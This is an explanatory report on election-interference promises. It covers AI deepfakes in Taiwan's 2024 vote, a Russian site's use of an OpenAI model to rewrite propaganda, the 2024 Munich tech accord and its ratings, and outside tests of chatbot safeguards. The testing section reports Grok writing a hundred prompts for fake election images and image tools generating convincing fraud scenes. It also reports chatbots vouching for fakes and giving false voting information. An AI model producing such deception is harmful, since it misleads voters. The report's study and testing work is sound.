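# Promises to protect elections from foreign AI interference, and what they predict for agreements on frontier AI

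## What was promised about AI and elections, and what keeping a promise means

Since 2018, governments and technology companies have promised, individually and jointly, to protect elections from foreign interference, and since 2024 many of those promises have been about artificial intelligence. The election promises are among the few commitments on AI old enough to have a record. That record also matters for agreements on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), which would demand far more of the same governments and companies.

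Taiwan elected a president and a parliament on 13 January 2024, a month before a group of technology companies signed the best known of these promises in Munich. On the day of the vote, clips on YouTube seemed to show Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics maker Foxconn, endorsing one of the candidates. Gou had dropped out of the race in November and endorsed nobody. According to Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024), the voice was "likely" AI-generated and the clips came from Storm-1376, Microsoft's name for a network linked to the Chinese Communist Party and also called Spamouflage or Dragonbridge. YouTube acted before many people heard the clips. The same network promoted AI-made memes that accused William Lai, the ruling party's candidate, of embezzlement. Their captions used the simplified characters of mainland China, which Taiwan does not use. This was the first time Microsoft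 had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. ASPI, a Canberra think tank, reported in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024) that it had found at least 490 more videos posted within a week, some with AI-generated presenters. They were about a 318-page "secret history" full of false accusations against the outgoing president.

Campaigns like this are older than generative AI, but they used to need a lot of people. Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people working on the 2016 American election and put out almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The best measurement of what AI adds comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the 22,889 articles published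 between April and November 2023 by DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian operation. Until 20 September the operators mostly copied stories word for word from a few partisan sites. After that they had an OpenAI model rewrite them. This came out because the published text sometimes included bits of the model's instructions. Daily output rose to 2.4 times that of the site's busier earlier period. The range of topics also widened, since the model could translate Russian state media and put a slant on mainstream American reports. In a survey experiment, the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. Wack and colleagues could not see what the operators spent or rule out some other change at the site in the same weeks, so it is only a reasonable inference from the output that AI made the propaganda cheaper.

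AI also makes it cheaper to publish in many languages. Storm-1376 was already publishing in 58, and a current model can write usable posts in dozens of them for almost nothing. But Ben Nimmo of OpenAI argued in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI did not supply distribution, since an operator still has to get the material in front of people in a believable way. Realism was limited too. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing (part II)* identified odd lip movements and blurred objects as signs that one anti-Lai video was fake. Both limits have since loosened. In October 2026 a likely AI-made video accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct drew more than 850,000 views in a day. Jessica Brandt recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's chatbots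 repeated the accusation to people who asked.

### What counts as interference

Foreign interference means covert, deceptive or coercive action, by or for a foreign state, to affect another country's election. It often takes the form of an influence operation, which is an organised campaign, usually under hidden or false identities, to change what people in another country believe or do. The G7 and the European Union use a broader term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), for coordinated, manipulative foreign activity in a country's public debate, whether or not an election is near. *Mitigating AI-Generated Disinformation* (De Agostini, Catena and Autolitano, 2024) quotes the EU's definition, which includes behaviour that merely "has the potential to negatively impact values, procedures, and political processes".

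Lying by a country's own campaigns falls outside the definition. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in a cloned Joe Biden voice urging them not to vote in the primary. An American political consultant had ordered the calls, and no foreign state was involved. The Munich accord would still cover them. Its term, "deceptive AI election content", means convincing AI-made audio, video or images that fake candidates or officials, or misinform people about how to vote, whoever made them. The term does not cover DC Weekly's articles, because they were text.

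Hacking voter rolls or counting machines is a separate problem, because it targets the voting process, not what voters believe. The American intelligence agencies' definition, as quoted by the January 6 Committee of the House of Representatives, limits "election interference" to activity aimed at registration, voting, counting and the reporting of results, and calls everything else "election influence". The agencies found that no foreign government tried to interfere in this narrow sense in the American elections of 2020 or 2022, according to the Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (2024). Microsoft caught accounts affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party posing as American voters before the 2022 midterms. These findings can both be right, because the agencies' definition counts such accounts as influence. A state that promised not to interfere, in the agencies' sense, could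 therefore run thousands of fake voter accounts without breaking its promise.

If a foreign state's television channel, under its own name and logo, tells viewers to vote for a particular candidate, that is influence rather than interference, because the state hides nothing and forces nobody. It becomes interference if accounts posing as locals remove the logo and share the broadcast on the state's behalf, because they conceal its source. The Australian Government's *Learn about foreign interference* draws the same line, saying that all governments try to influence others and that doing so openly is acceptable. Other definitions are wider. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) counts any intentional, coordinated activity by one state to influence opinion in another, and it monitors open state outlets as well as covert ones, so its tally of over 2,100 information operations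 is not a tally of interference.

A domestic influencer on a secret foreign payroll is a harder case. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over Tenet Media, a video company in Tennessee. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, RT sent the company about $9.7 million in ten months, nearly 90% of its bank deposits, through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. The note on one $318,800 wire described it as a purchase of iPhones. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* reported that, according to prosecutors, two of Tenet's star commentators did not know who was paying them. An indictment is only an allegation, and both defendants were at large when prosecutors unsealed it.

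If the allegations are true, the arrangement was interference because a state was secretly behind the money and the editing, even though the commentators may have believed every word they said. It closely fits the definition in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Countering Foreign Interference in Australia*, which covers activity that a foreign power has "directed or subsidised" if the activity is clandestine or deceptive and harms the country's interests. The connection to an election is weaker, because prosecutors described the aim as widening domestic divisions, with videos on immigration and inflation, and did not say that RT was trying to elect anyone. The case also shows that open and covert channels can substitute for each other. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in the indictment that RT built what its editor-in-chief called an "entire empire of covert projects" after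 sanctions and distributors had pushed it off the air in the West. As the Justice Department's announcement describes it, the scheme did not involve AI, so no promise about AI would have covered it.

### Who can promise what

A promise of restraint is a promise not to interfere. It is useful only from a party that might otherwise interfere, which in practice means a state, promising for itself and for whoever acts on its behalf. Xi Jinping reportedly assured Joe Biden in November 2023 that China would not interfere in the coming American election.

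Companies mostly make promises of defence, in which they undertake to prevent, detect or label interference by others. The signatories of the Munich accord made such a promise in February 2024. Governments can also make these promises, or press companies to make them. The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers calls for reliable ways to authenticate content, including provenance signals, which are watermarks or signed metadata that record how a piece of media was made. Because governments wrote the code and companies would have to carry it out, it is easy to credit or blame the wrong party.

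A promise of response commits whoever makes it to expose or punish interference once somebody has found it. For example, US Executive Order 13848 of 2018 requires the Director of National Intelligence to deliver an assessment of foreign interference within 45 days after a federal election, and it sets up sanctions on foreigners whom the government finds responsible. Only states can impose sanctions or prosecute. A company can do little to an operator in Moscow or Beijing beyond banning accounts and publishing what it found.

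### Did they keep it, and how would anyone know?

People often confuse four questions: whether a party did what it promised (observance), whether anyone else could establish that (verification), who was behind an operation (attribution), and whether the operation changed votes. The 2020 American election shows how the answers can differ. The assessment required by the order was due on 18 December 2020, but the classified version reached the president and Congress on 7 January 2021, so the government missed that part of its promise by about three weeks. Anyone could verify this because the dates were public. On attribution, the agencies judged that Russia and Iran had both run influence campaigns. The published version, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 U.S. Federal Elections* (2021), does not assess whether these affected the outcome, because the agencies study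 foreign actors and do not analyse American public opinion.

The public cares most about the last question, which also has the poorest evidence. In Taiwan, Lai won the presidency but his party lost its majority in parliament. ASPI's researchers took Lai's win as a sign that Beijing had failed to swing the vote, and thought the cost of living explained the lost majority better than propaganda did, but they also called the effect difficult to assess. Nobody can rerun the election without the videos, and audience figures don't show whether viewers changed their minds. Researchers still argue about the effect of the Internet Research Agency's posts, which reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. Both an election with no visible damage and a successful deception are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone kept a promise. A company may label every fake it promised to label and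 still miss one that deceives voters.

How easily a promise can be verified depends a good deal on its kind. An outsider with no knowledge of espionage can test a promise to label AI-made images by uploading one to a platform and seeing whether a label appears. A promise of restraint is much harder to verify, because a state keeps it by not doing something, and the only way to show a breach is to attribute an operation to that state. For promises of defence, the usual evidence is the party's own account of what it did, which can be accurate but counts as verification only when somebody else can check it.

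Parties can also have a high rate of compliance without being very willing to cooperate. They will nearly always keep a shallow agreement, which requires little beyond what they would do anyway. A deep agreement requires difficult changes, so a middling record on one may be better evidence of willingness to cooperate than a perfect record on a shallow one.

### How investigators attribute an operation

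Attribution means establishing, to a stated degree of confidence, who is behind an operation. It usually starts with data that only a company holds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts whose users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and asked ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other operators who had the chatbot polish their internal work reports, which showed the company how they worked. Payments also leave traces, such as the wires in the RT case. One of the Taiwan videos used a virtual presenter that D-ID, an American company, offers only to paying subscribers, so a billing record should exist.

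The next step is to look for infrastructure that supposedly unrelated outlets share, such as servers, domain registrations or software. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) built its "Exposure Matrix" to connect the channels that spread material with the systems underneath them, according to its report *Dismantling the Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) house of cards*. In Taiwan the operators had wiped most of the metadata from the "secret history", but what remained showed that its author had used a word processor common only in mainland China.

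Investigators then compare behaviour with earlier campaigns. ASPI found that accounts attacking Lai had previously attacked Chinese dissidents and a Chinese virologist, which is good evidence of a common operator. It also noted that they tended to post between 9am and 9pm Beijing time, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Taipei is in the same time zone. Shared content can also mislead, and when one operation reused images that another had posted, OpenAI judged this insufficient to prove a connection. Evidence that a machine wrote a text does not identify who ordered it either. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked prompts and repeated wording to show that a language model produced the articles of a pro-Russian campaign, but this method can identify at most the class of model.

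Showing that the Russian government directs a group of accounts, and not only that they operate from Russia, often takes intelligence such as intercepted messages, informants' reports or seized documents. States also hire marketing firms, partly to hide their own role. Governments seldom publish the intelligence that links a state to the accounts. American law requires the intelligence director to release as much of the election assessment as possible while protecting sources and methods, so the public tends to get the conclusion without the evidence.

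Careful investigators state how confident they are in each claim. American intelligence agencies use "very likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 95%, and separately rate their confidence as low, moderate or high according to the quality of the evidence. Companies use the same terms but don't always define them. Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party ran a set of fake American accounts. OpenAI thought the accounts it investigated "very likely" originated in Russia, but did not say that the Russian state directed them. It also could not determine how they were related to some real people in Israel who seemed to represent the same front organisation. Tracing accounts to a country is not enough to show that its government broke a promise of restraint, because the government can always reply that private citizens were responsible.

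### The law on intervention

International law already forbids states to intervene in each other's internal affairs. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, in which the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had broken this rule by arming, training and financing the contra rebels. The court held that an intervention is unlawful only if it meets two conditions. It must concern matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system, and elections clearly qualify. It must also use coercion, which the court called the "very essence" of unlawful intervention.

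Lawyers disagree about whether deception counts as coercion. On the narrow reading, coercion means forcing a state to do something against its will, and a voter who believed a fake video has still chosen freely. Jens David Ohlin argued in 2017 that the Russian campaign of 2016 fits the idea of coercion poorly, and that the real wrong was violating a people's right to determine its own affairs. Michael Schmitt, who led the drafting of the Tallinn Manuals on the law of cyber operations, took a broader view in 2018. He argued that voters who do not know a foreign state is speaking cannot weigh what they hear, so hiding the speaker takes away some of their freedom of choice. Lawyers agree more about the clearest cases. Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the State Department, said in 2016 that a cyber operation that manipulates another country's election results would clearly break the rule against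 intervention, and few would object to an openly labelled broadcast. The AI-made Gou recording falls between these cases, where lawyers disagree. A fake message giving voters the wrong polling day is closer to coercion, because it can stop them from voting at all.

The United Nations norms on state conduct in cyberspace do not resolve the dispute. In 2015 a group of experts from twenty countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven norms, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report. The norms are voluntary, and none is specific to elections. Under one of them, states should not knowingly let others use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts by digital means. Whether a deepfake aimed at voters is such an act depends on the same argument about coercion.

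## The 2024 Munich tech accord and the companies' own reports

On 16 February 2024, twenty technology companies signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. Executives from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and other companies announced it. Elon Musk's X also signed, which *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) called one of the day's biggest surprises, because Musk had sharply cut the platform's moderation teams. Midjourney, a popular image generator, did not sign. The Munich Security Conference later listed 27 signatories, counting Microsoft and its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub separately.

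No government was a party to the accord, although several politicians spoke at the launch, including Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, and Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee. The Munich Security Conference (2024) quotes Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, on why "we signed this accord", but the list of signatories includes neither her nor the Parliament. Companies promised defensive measures, but the accord did not oblige any state to act, or to refrain from making deepfakes of another country's candidates.

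### The eight steps

The companies set out seven goals, such as prevention and public awareness, and committed to eight steps. The wording of nearly every step reduces what a company must do.

| Step | Wording that limits it | Roughly the least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology against deceptive content | "Working toward" attaching machine-readable marks, "as appropriate" | Invest in watermarking without yet marking everything |
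| 2. Assess models for risk | Only models "in scope"; no method, no duty to publish | An internal assessment that nobody else sees |
| 3. Detect deceptive content on platforms | "Seeking to detect"; methods that this "might include" | A way for users to report suspected fakes |
| 4. Address what the company detects | "Seeking to appropriately address"; "may include" | Label a fake and leave it up |
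| 5. Work with other companies | "Exploring pathways to share" tools and signals | Share best practices and discuss sharing tools |
| 6. Be transparent with the public | "For instance" | Publish the policy on such content |
| 7. Engage with outside experts | "Continuing", "through established channels" | Carry on with existing meetings |
| 8. Raise public awareness | "Supporting efforts", "for instance" | Support somebody else's media-literacy campaign |

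The fourth step covers only content that a company detects, so a company that searches less has less to address. The companies also did not promise to ban or remove anything. Even the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University that criticised the accord as unenforceable, said it included commitments to remove deceptive content when needed, which the text does not contain. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the looseness, telling O'Brien and Swenson that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that nobody was trying to impose a straitjacket.

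Some of the hedging was honest, because no detector catches every fake and anyone can strip the metadata from an image in seconds. The companies could not have kept a promise to find or mark everything. But they could have promised things within their control, such as marking every image their own tools produce or reviewing reports from election officials within a day. The accord contains no such numbers or deadlines. It also lists "evaluation" among its goals, meaning a collective effort to learn from what happened, but none of its eight steps commits anyone to that effort.

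The Brennan Center pointed out that about half of the original signatories had already made the same or similar promises to the Biden administration in the summer of 2023. For those companies the accord was fairly shallow, since it mostly asked them to continue with what they had already promised.

### What the accord left out

The accord does not cover text, so the companies promised nothing about chatbots that give voters wrong information in writing. The Brennan Center considered this a notable gap in 2024, because people were already using chatbots to spread election misinformation. The accord also excludes footage misleadingly edited without AI, although the companies acknowledged that such "cheapfakes" can serve the same purposes.

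The accord exempts models and demos that are for research or meant mainly for business customers. The companies said these present different risks. The business exemption could matter a lot, because a customer can build a licensed model into an app that the public uses. Warner later asked the companies whether their licence terms made such customers attach provenance signals, which the accord does not require. The accord does cover open models, which people can download and run themselves, but their developers cannot see what people then make with them. The Brennan Center therefore found the commitments from Stability AI and Meta unconvincing.

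The promises on detection cover only content meant for the public on the signatories' own platforms. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire went out by telephone, so those promises did not cover them, and only the accord's steps on AI models could have helped.

Finally, the steps ran only "through 2024". Germany held a federal election in February 2025, less than two months after they ended.

### Three rounds of reports

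The accord required no reporting beyond its general commitment to transparency. Soon after the launch, the Brennan Center asked each company for monthly reports with figures, such as how much AI-generated content it had removed and how many of its moderators spoke the languages of the countries holding elections. A year later, the Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed what the companies had disclosed.

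The signatories had three opportunities to report. In letters dated 14 May 2024, Warner (2024) asked them nine questions and gave them ten days to answer. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2024) said the letters went to every signatory, although the Brennan Center found that nobody had contacted Zefr, an advertising technology company. In September 2024, the accord's website published progress updates from companies that chose to send one. In December, the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 signatories, and twelve responded.

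About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half provided an update for the accord's website or answered the Center. The companies apparently gave a powerful senator's letter higher priority than their own website. Only ElevenLabs (a voice-cloning company), Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported all three times. Companies that reported addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments, and 75% in the replies to Warner. Any mention of a commitment counted as addressing it, so these percentages do not show how many commitments the companies kept.

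The Brennan Center gave each commitment in each report one of three ratings. "Commitment met per self-report" meant the company described specific actions covering most of the examples in the accord. "Demonstrated partial satisfaction" meant it gave only partial evidence, and "failure to report/no progress" meant it gave no information. The Center's more detailed files call this last rating "commitment not met". The researchers marked a commitment as not applicable if it made no sense for a company's products. For example, they did not expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deepfakes.

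They also assumed good faith and checked none of the claims. The best rating therefore means that a company described its work fully, but nobody outside the company had verified the description.

### Adobe's ratings, and what "not met" means

Adobe, which makes Photoshop and an AI image generator called Firefly, shows how the method worked. The Brennan Center rated it as follows:

| Commitment | Reply to Warner | Website update | Reply to the Center | Overall |
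|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| 2. Assessing models | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 3. Detection | Partial | Not met | Not met | Partial |
| 4. Addressing content | Partial | Not met | Not met | Partial |
| 5. Work with industry | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| 6. Transparency | Partial | Not met | Not met | Partial |
| 7. Outside experts | Met | Partial | Not met | Met |
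| 8. Public awareness | Met | Met | Not met | Met |

The overall rating is the best of the three. Adobe did well on technology because it attaches signed metadata to images from Firefly and co-founded C2PA, the coalition behind the most widely used standard for such metadata. It got only a partial rating on transparency because its public reports mostly covered its content policies and government requests, with little on the safety of its AI tools. It never replied to the Center, so it got "not met" eight times in that column.

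Adobe's only overall rating of "not met" was for assessing its models, which it mentioned neither to Warner nor on the website. But none of Warner's nine questions was about assessing models. They covered topics such as provenance signals, public education, detection tools and help for people who had been impersonated, so Adobe could have answered all nine in full and still been rated "not met" on this commitment. The rating would be the same whether Adobe had tested Firefly thoroughly for election risks or not at all.

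According to the Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of all "not met" ratings came from companies that had sent no report, and the other 34.5% from reports that did not address a commitment. The rating is therefore only weak evidence that a company did no work, though it is good evidence that the company did not account for its work. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, "failed" seven of the eight commitments overall, although its owner, Microsoft, had replied on its behalf to Warner and to the Center. The Center counted only the passages that mentioned GitHub by name.

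The Brennan Center's ratings were also sometimes too generous. It rated Google "met" on all eight commitments overall. Google's reply to the Center was mostly about other promises, including the Seoul commitments on frontier AI, and on public awareness it only referred back to the company's website update. The Center had rated that update as partial on public awareness, yet it rated the reply "met". This didn't change Google's overall rating, because the company had given Warner a fuller answer.

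The difference did matter for Amazon. Its overall "met" for assessing models comes from a statement that Schrantz (2025) emailed for the company twelve days after the deadline. The statement describes tests "across a range of threat domains" and work with other companies on risks such as chemical and nuclear weapons, but never mentions elections. The Center also read web pages that companies linked to, so it may have had better evidence than the email. I still wouldn't put much weight on any single cell in the file, and the participation figures are more reliable than the ratings.

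### Defenders and critics

The best argument for the accord is that one company can't do some of this work alone. A watermark helps voters only if the platform where they see an image can read the watermark, so developers and platforms have to agree on standards. The accord named two as examples, C2PA's metadata and Google's SynthID watermark. In 2024 the Brennan Center hoped Google would share SynthID with the other signatories, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced it would add SynthID to its images. This is the kind of cooperation the signatories promised, though nobody has shown that the accord led to it.

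Some companies also reported spending. Google told Warner about a €25 million investment, which the Center cited as an example of good reporting. The Center's main assessment describes the money as a contribution to the Global Fact Check Fund, but its appendix describes it as funding for media-literacy programmes, so its purpose is unclear. Neither document shows whether Google would have spent the money without the accord.

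The accord also gave outsiders specific commitments to ask the companies about. Warner called these commitments "high-level" but a "clear roadmap", and most of the signatories answered him in writing. O'Brien and Swenson thought that the accord's vague wording and lack of binding requirements had probably helped to attract such a varied group of signatories.

The critics' main complaint is that nobody could check the companies' answers. The Brennan Center found that the accord had no agreed metrics, did not provide for audits and did not include civil society groups as participants, so each company reported whatever it chose. Some answers were too general for an outsider to prove or disprove. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform". Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative as evidence of cooperation but did not say what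 it had contributed.

For future accords, the Center proposed that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, with a board of experts from academia and civil society supervising the auditors. No auditor would then depend for its fee on the company it was examining. But auditors also need something definite to measure. If a company has promised only to "seek" to detect fakes, an auditor can confirm little more than that the company tried. The Center's other recommendation, detailed rules on what to report, would therefore have to come first. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve on the AI* (2025) suggested the Santa Clara Principles as a model. This existing transparency standard for social media companies calls for figures on enforcement and on the accuracy of automated decisions.

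### After the accord expired

In February 2025 the Munich Security Conference and the Democracy and Culture Foundation held a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI and elections. Twenty-five people from technology companies, government, academia and civil society attended. The organisers reported no new commitments. Shortly before the conference, Just Security had urged the companies to replace the expiring accord with something longer-lasting, including steady staffing for safety teams and better access to data for researchers. Access had worsened because Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, and X had made its data prohibitively expensive.

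Meta had already changed its policies by then. On 7 January 2025, a week after the accord's commitments expired, it announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, which had worked with more than 90 organisations. It also cut back the automated systems that look for posts breaking its rules, and Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that it would catch "less bad stuff" as a result. The *Meta Election Integrity Letter* (2026) from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, signed by 19 members of the House of Representatives, complains that Meta kept fact-checking partnerships in other countries while withdrawing them from American users.

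Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write and rate. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Meta (2026) argues that this reduces bias. The House members object that Meta used to remove or demote posts that fact-checkers or its own filters had flagged, whereas a note does nothing to stop a post from spreading.

The accord probably would not have prevented any of this even if it had still been in force, because it has no requirements on fact-checking or staffing. According to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, the *New York Times* reported in September 2024, while the accord was still in force, that Meta had no election "war room" that year. In its plan for 2026, Meta says it "continues" to run an Election Operations Center that monitors its platforms in real time. The two accounts may just describe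 different arrangements under different names, but outsiders have no staffing figures to check this.

A study by Katzenbach, Kuznetsova and Dubois, summarised in ZeMKI's *New publication on election related policies of social media platforms* (2026), found that many platforms had scaled back some of their election commitments in recent years. A February 2026 report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Just Security's *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do to Help Mitigate Escalating Political*, described "consequential changes" to moderation policies before the midterms.

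Warner tried again on 16 March 2026. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) names 17 recipients, including Midjourney and other companies that had never signed the accord. This time he asked for more specific measures. The accord had companies "working toward" marking content "as appropriate", but Warner (2026) wanted provenance signals, including prominent visible watermarks, on any media their products create. He also wanted platforms to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules, which would let researchers see what a platform had acted on and look for what it had missed.

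But Warner pressed less hard for answers in the new letter. In 2024 he had asked numbered questions with a deadline, whereas in 2026 he said only that he would "welcome" public commitments. Three months later, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) discusses the letter and the companies' plans but doesn't mention any replies.

On 17 June 2026, 24 civil society organisations published an open letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), asking companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections and to publish information on how they carried it out. The organisations called the accord an important starting place but said its implementation had varied. They also went beyond it by asking for transparency reports before and after the November elections, and for restrictions on what chatbots tell people about voting.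 Neither they nor Warner mentioned a successor to the accord, and both referred back to the 2024 text, so probably nobody had signed one by then.

### Plans for the 2026 midterms

By 10 June 2026, Bernard had found current election plans from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Microsoft, which had made several commitments before the 2024 elections, did not appear to have updated them. Musk's xAI had no clear election policies, and its chatbot would reportedly endorse candidates. ElevenLabs and Snap had standing election policies.

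The plans covered some things the accord had left out, especially chatbots' answers. The civil society groups wanted chatbots to send people who asked about voting to official sources instead of answering. Alongside Claude's answer, Anthropic shows a banner that directs users to a nonpartisan voting guide (*An update on our election safeguards*, April 2026). OpenAI puts information on registration and polling places in ChatGPT, with links to official sources (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026).

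OpenAI also banned political advertising and mass-produced campaign messages. In October it added a rule that requests for pictures of election interference would produce cartoon-like images, so that people would be less likely to mistake them for evidence. It also previewed a public tool that shows whether an image carries the company's watermark or metadata, so outsiders can check this part of its promise. The tool cannot identify an image if someone has removed both.

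The plans also had gaps. Bernard noted that Google did not discuss how it stops people from making deceptive content with its image and video generators, and that its elections page still mentioned a Gemini feature the company seemed to have discontinued. Meta described its labels for AI content on Facebook and Instagram but not the safeguards on its own AI models. Each company can also change its plan at any time without asking the others. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* presented OpenAI's plan as building on the 2024 commitments, but neither OpenAI's plan nor Meta's mentions the accord.

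Meta said it had spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the past decade, "including to protect elections". That total does not show how much Meta spent on elections, or whether that spending was rising or falling. In August 2026 the House members asked Meta how many staff and how much money it had devoted to American elections in 2020, 2024 and 2026. They also asked how long it took to remove deepfakes of candidates, and gave the company until 18 September to answer.

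## Outside tests of the safeguards and of how much AI deception reached voters

The Brennan Center's ratings of the Munich accord relied on the companies' own accounts, which nobody had checked. Outsiders can check the products, though, because anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for a fake photograph and see what comes back. The Center did this between February and August 2026 and published a brief that August called *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*

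### What the chatbots refused and what they made

The researchers first tried to get six popular chatbots to endorse false claims about rigged voting machines, noncitizen voting and similar theories, using questions based on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six rejected the claims, even when pressed. Lawrence Norden, one of the brief's seven authors, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that he had feared the chatbots would endorse the claims because they tend to end up agreeing with whoever is asking.

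The details were less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. For example, Claude explained why bribing one election worker would not be enough to rig an election, but wrongly added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

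The researchers then asked the chatbots to write a hundred prompts for deceptive images that could serve as fake evidence. Most refused, saying this would spread disinformation. Grok, from Musk's xAI, wrote all hundred, and in one run it said that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

Tools that make images, video and audio had weaker safeguards. Every one the researchers tested produced at least some convincing fakes, though some refused particular requests. The fakes depicted a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, among other things. Some tools added government seals or real officials without being asked.

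Finally, the researchers showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most of the chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots sometimes matched a fake to a real event or credited it to a real photographer. A voter who used a chatbot to check a suspicious picture could therefore become more convinced that it was real.

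In October 2026 the Center repeated the image requests. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real improvement at only one of the six companies, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. The other three companies had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

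OpenAI did much worse in another test that month. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked OpenAI's new image generator for images illustrating false claims about midterm candidates. The generator produced them 80% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). Both results may be right, because a safeguard against pictures of ballot fraud might not cover pictures that embarrass a candidate.

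Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, cited tests of six popular models as evidence that people can easily bypass the safeguards. The article shares an author with the Center's brief, so it offers little independent confirmation, but other groups have had similar results. The Tow Center at Columbia University asked six generators for pictures of fifteen public figures at a protest, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo deepfaked himself you can too* described the generators' restrictions as a "patchwork".

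### Why a written policy is weak evidence

An older test shows how far a company's policy can be from what its product does. In March 2024, weeks after the Munich signing, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Fake Image Factories*, a test of 40 prompts on Midjourney and on tools from OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI. The group found that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases, although all four companies prohibited "misleading" content, as Michigan Public (2024) noted. Three of the four had signed the accord, and each could truthfully have reported that it had a policy on deceptive images.

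Refusals can also be temporary. Michigan Public reported in August 2024 that ChatGPT had declined to draw someone stuffing a ballot drop box. In the Brennan Center's first tests in 2026, ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes of election fraud, and by October it was drawing cartoons. The record of chatbots' written answers is much more detailed. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They found gradual drift and sudden shifts in the answers. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, but others had no known explanation.

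An outside test therefore measures how well a safeguard works in one version of a product at one time, not whether the company kept its promises. None of the failures in 2026 broke the accord, because it had expired and its signatories had never promised that their tools would refuse every deceptive request. But the failures show that a company could have kept its promises under the accord while its product still made convincing fakes on request.

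### What the exclusion of text left uncovered

The accord's exclusion of text had consequences within months. In August 2024, *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information* (Clapman, 2024) reported that Grok had told users of X that Kamala Harris could not take over the top of the Democratic ticket. X had signed the accord, but its promises did not cover this error.

The most detailed recent test of voting information comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026. They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions about disputed claims for each of ten American states, in English and Spanish, and checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources.

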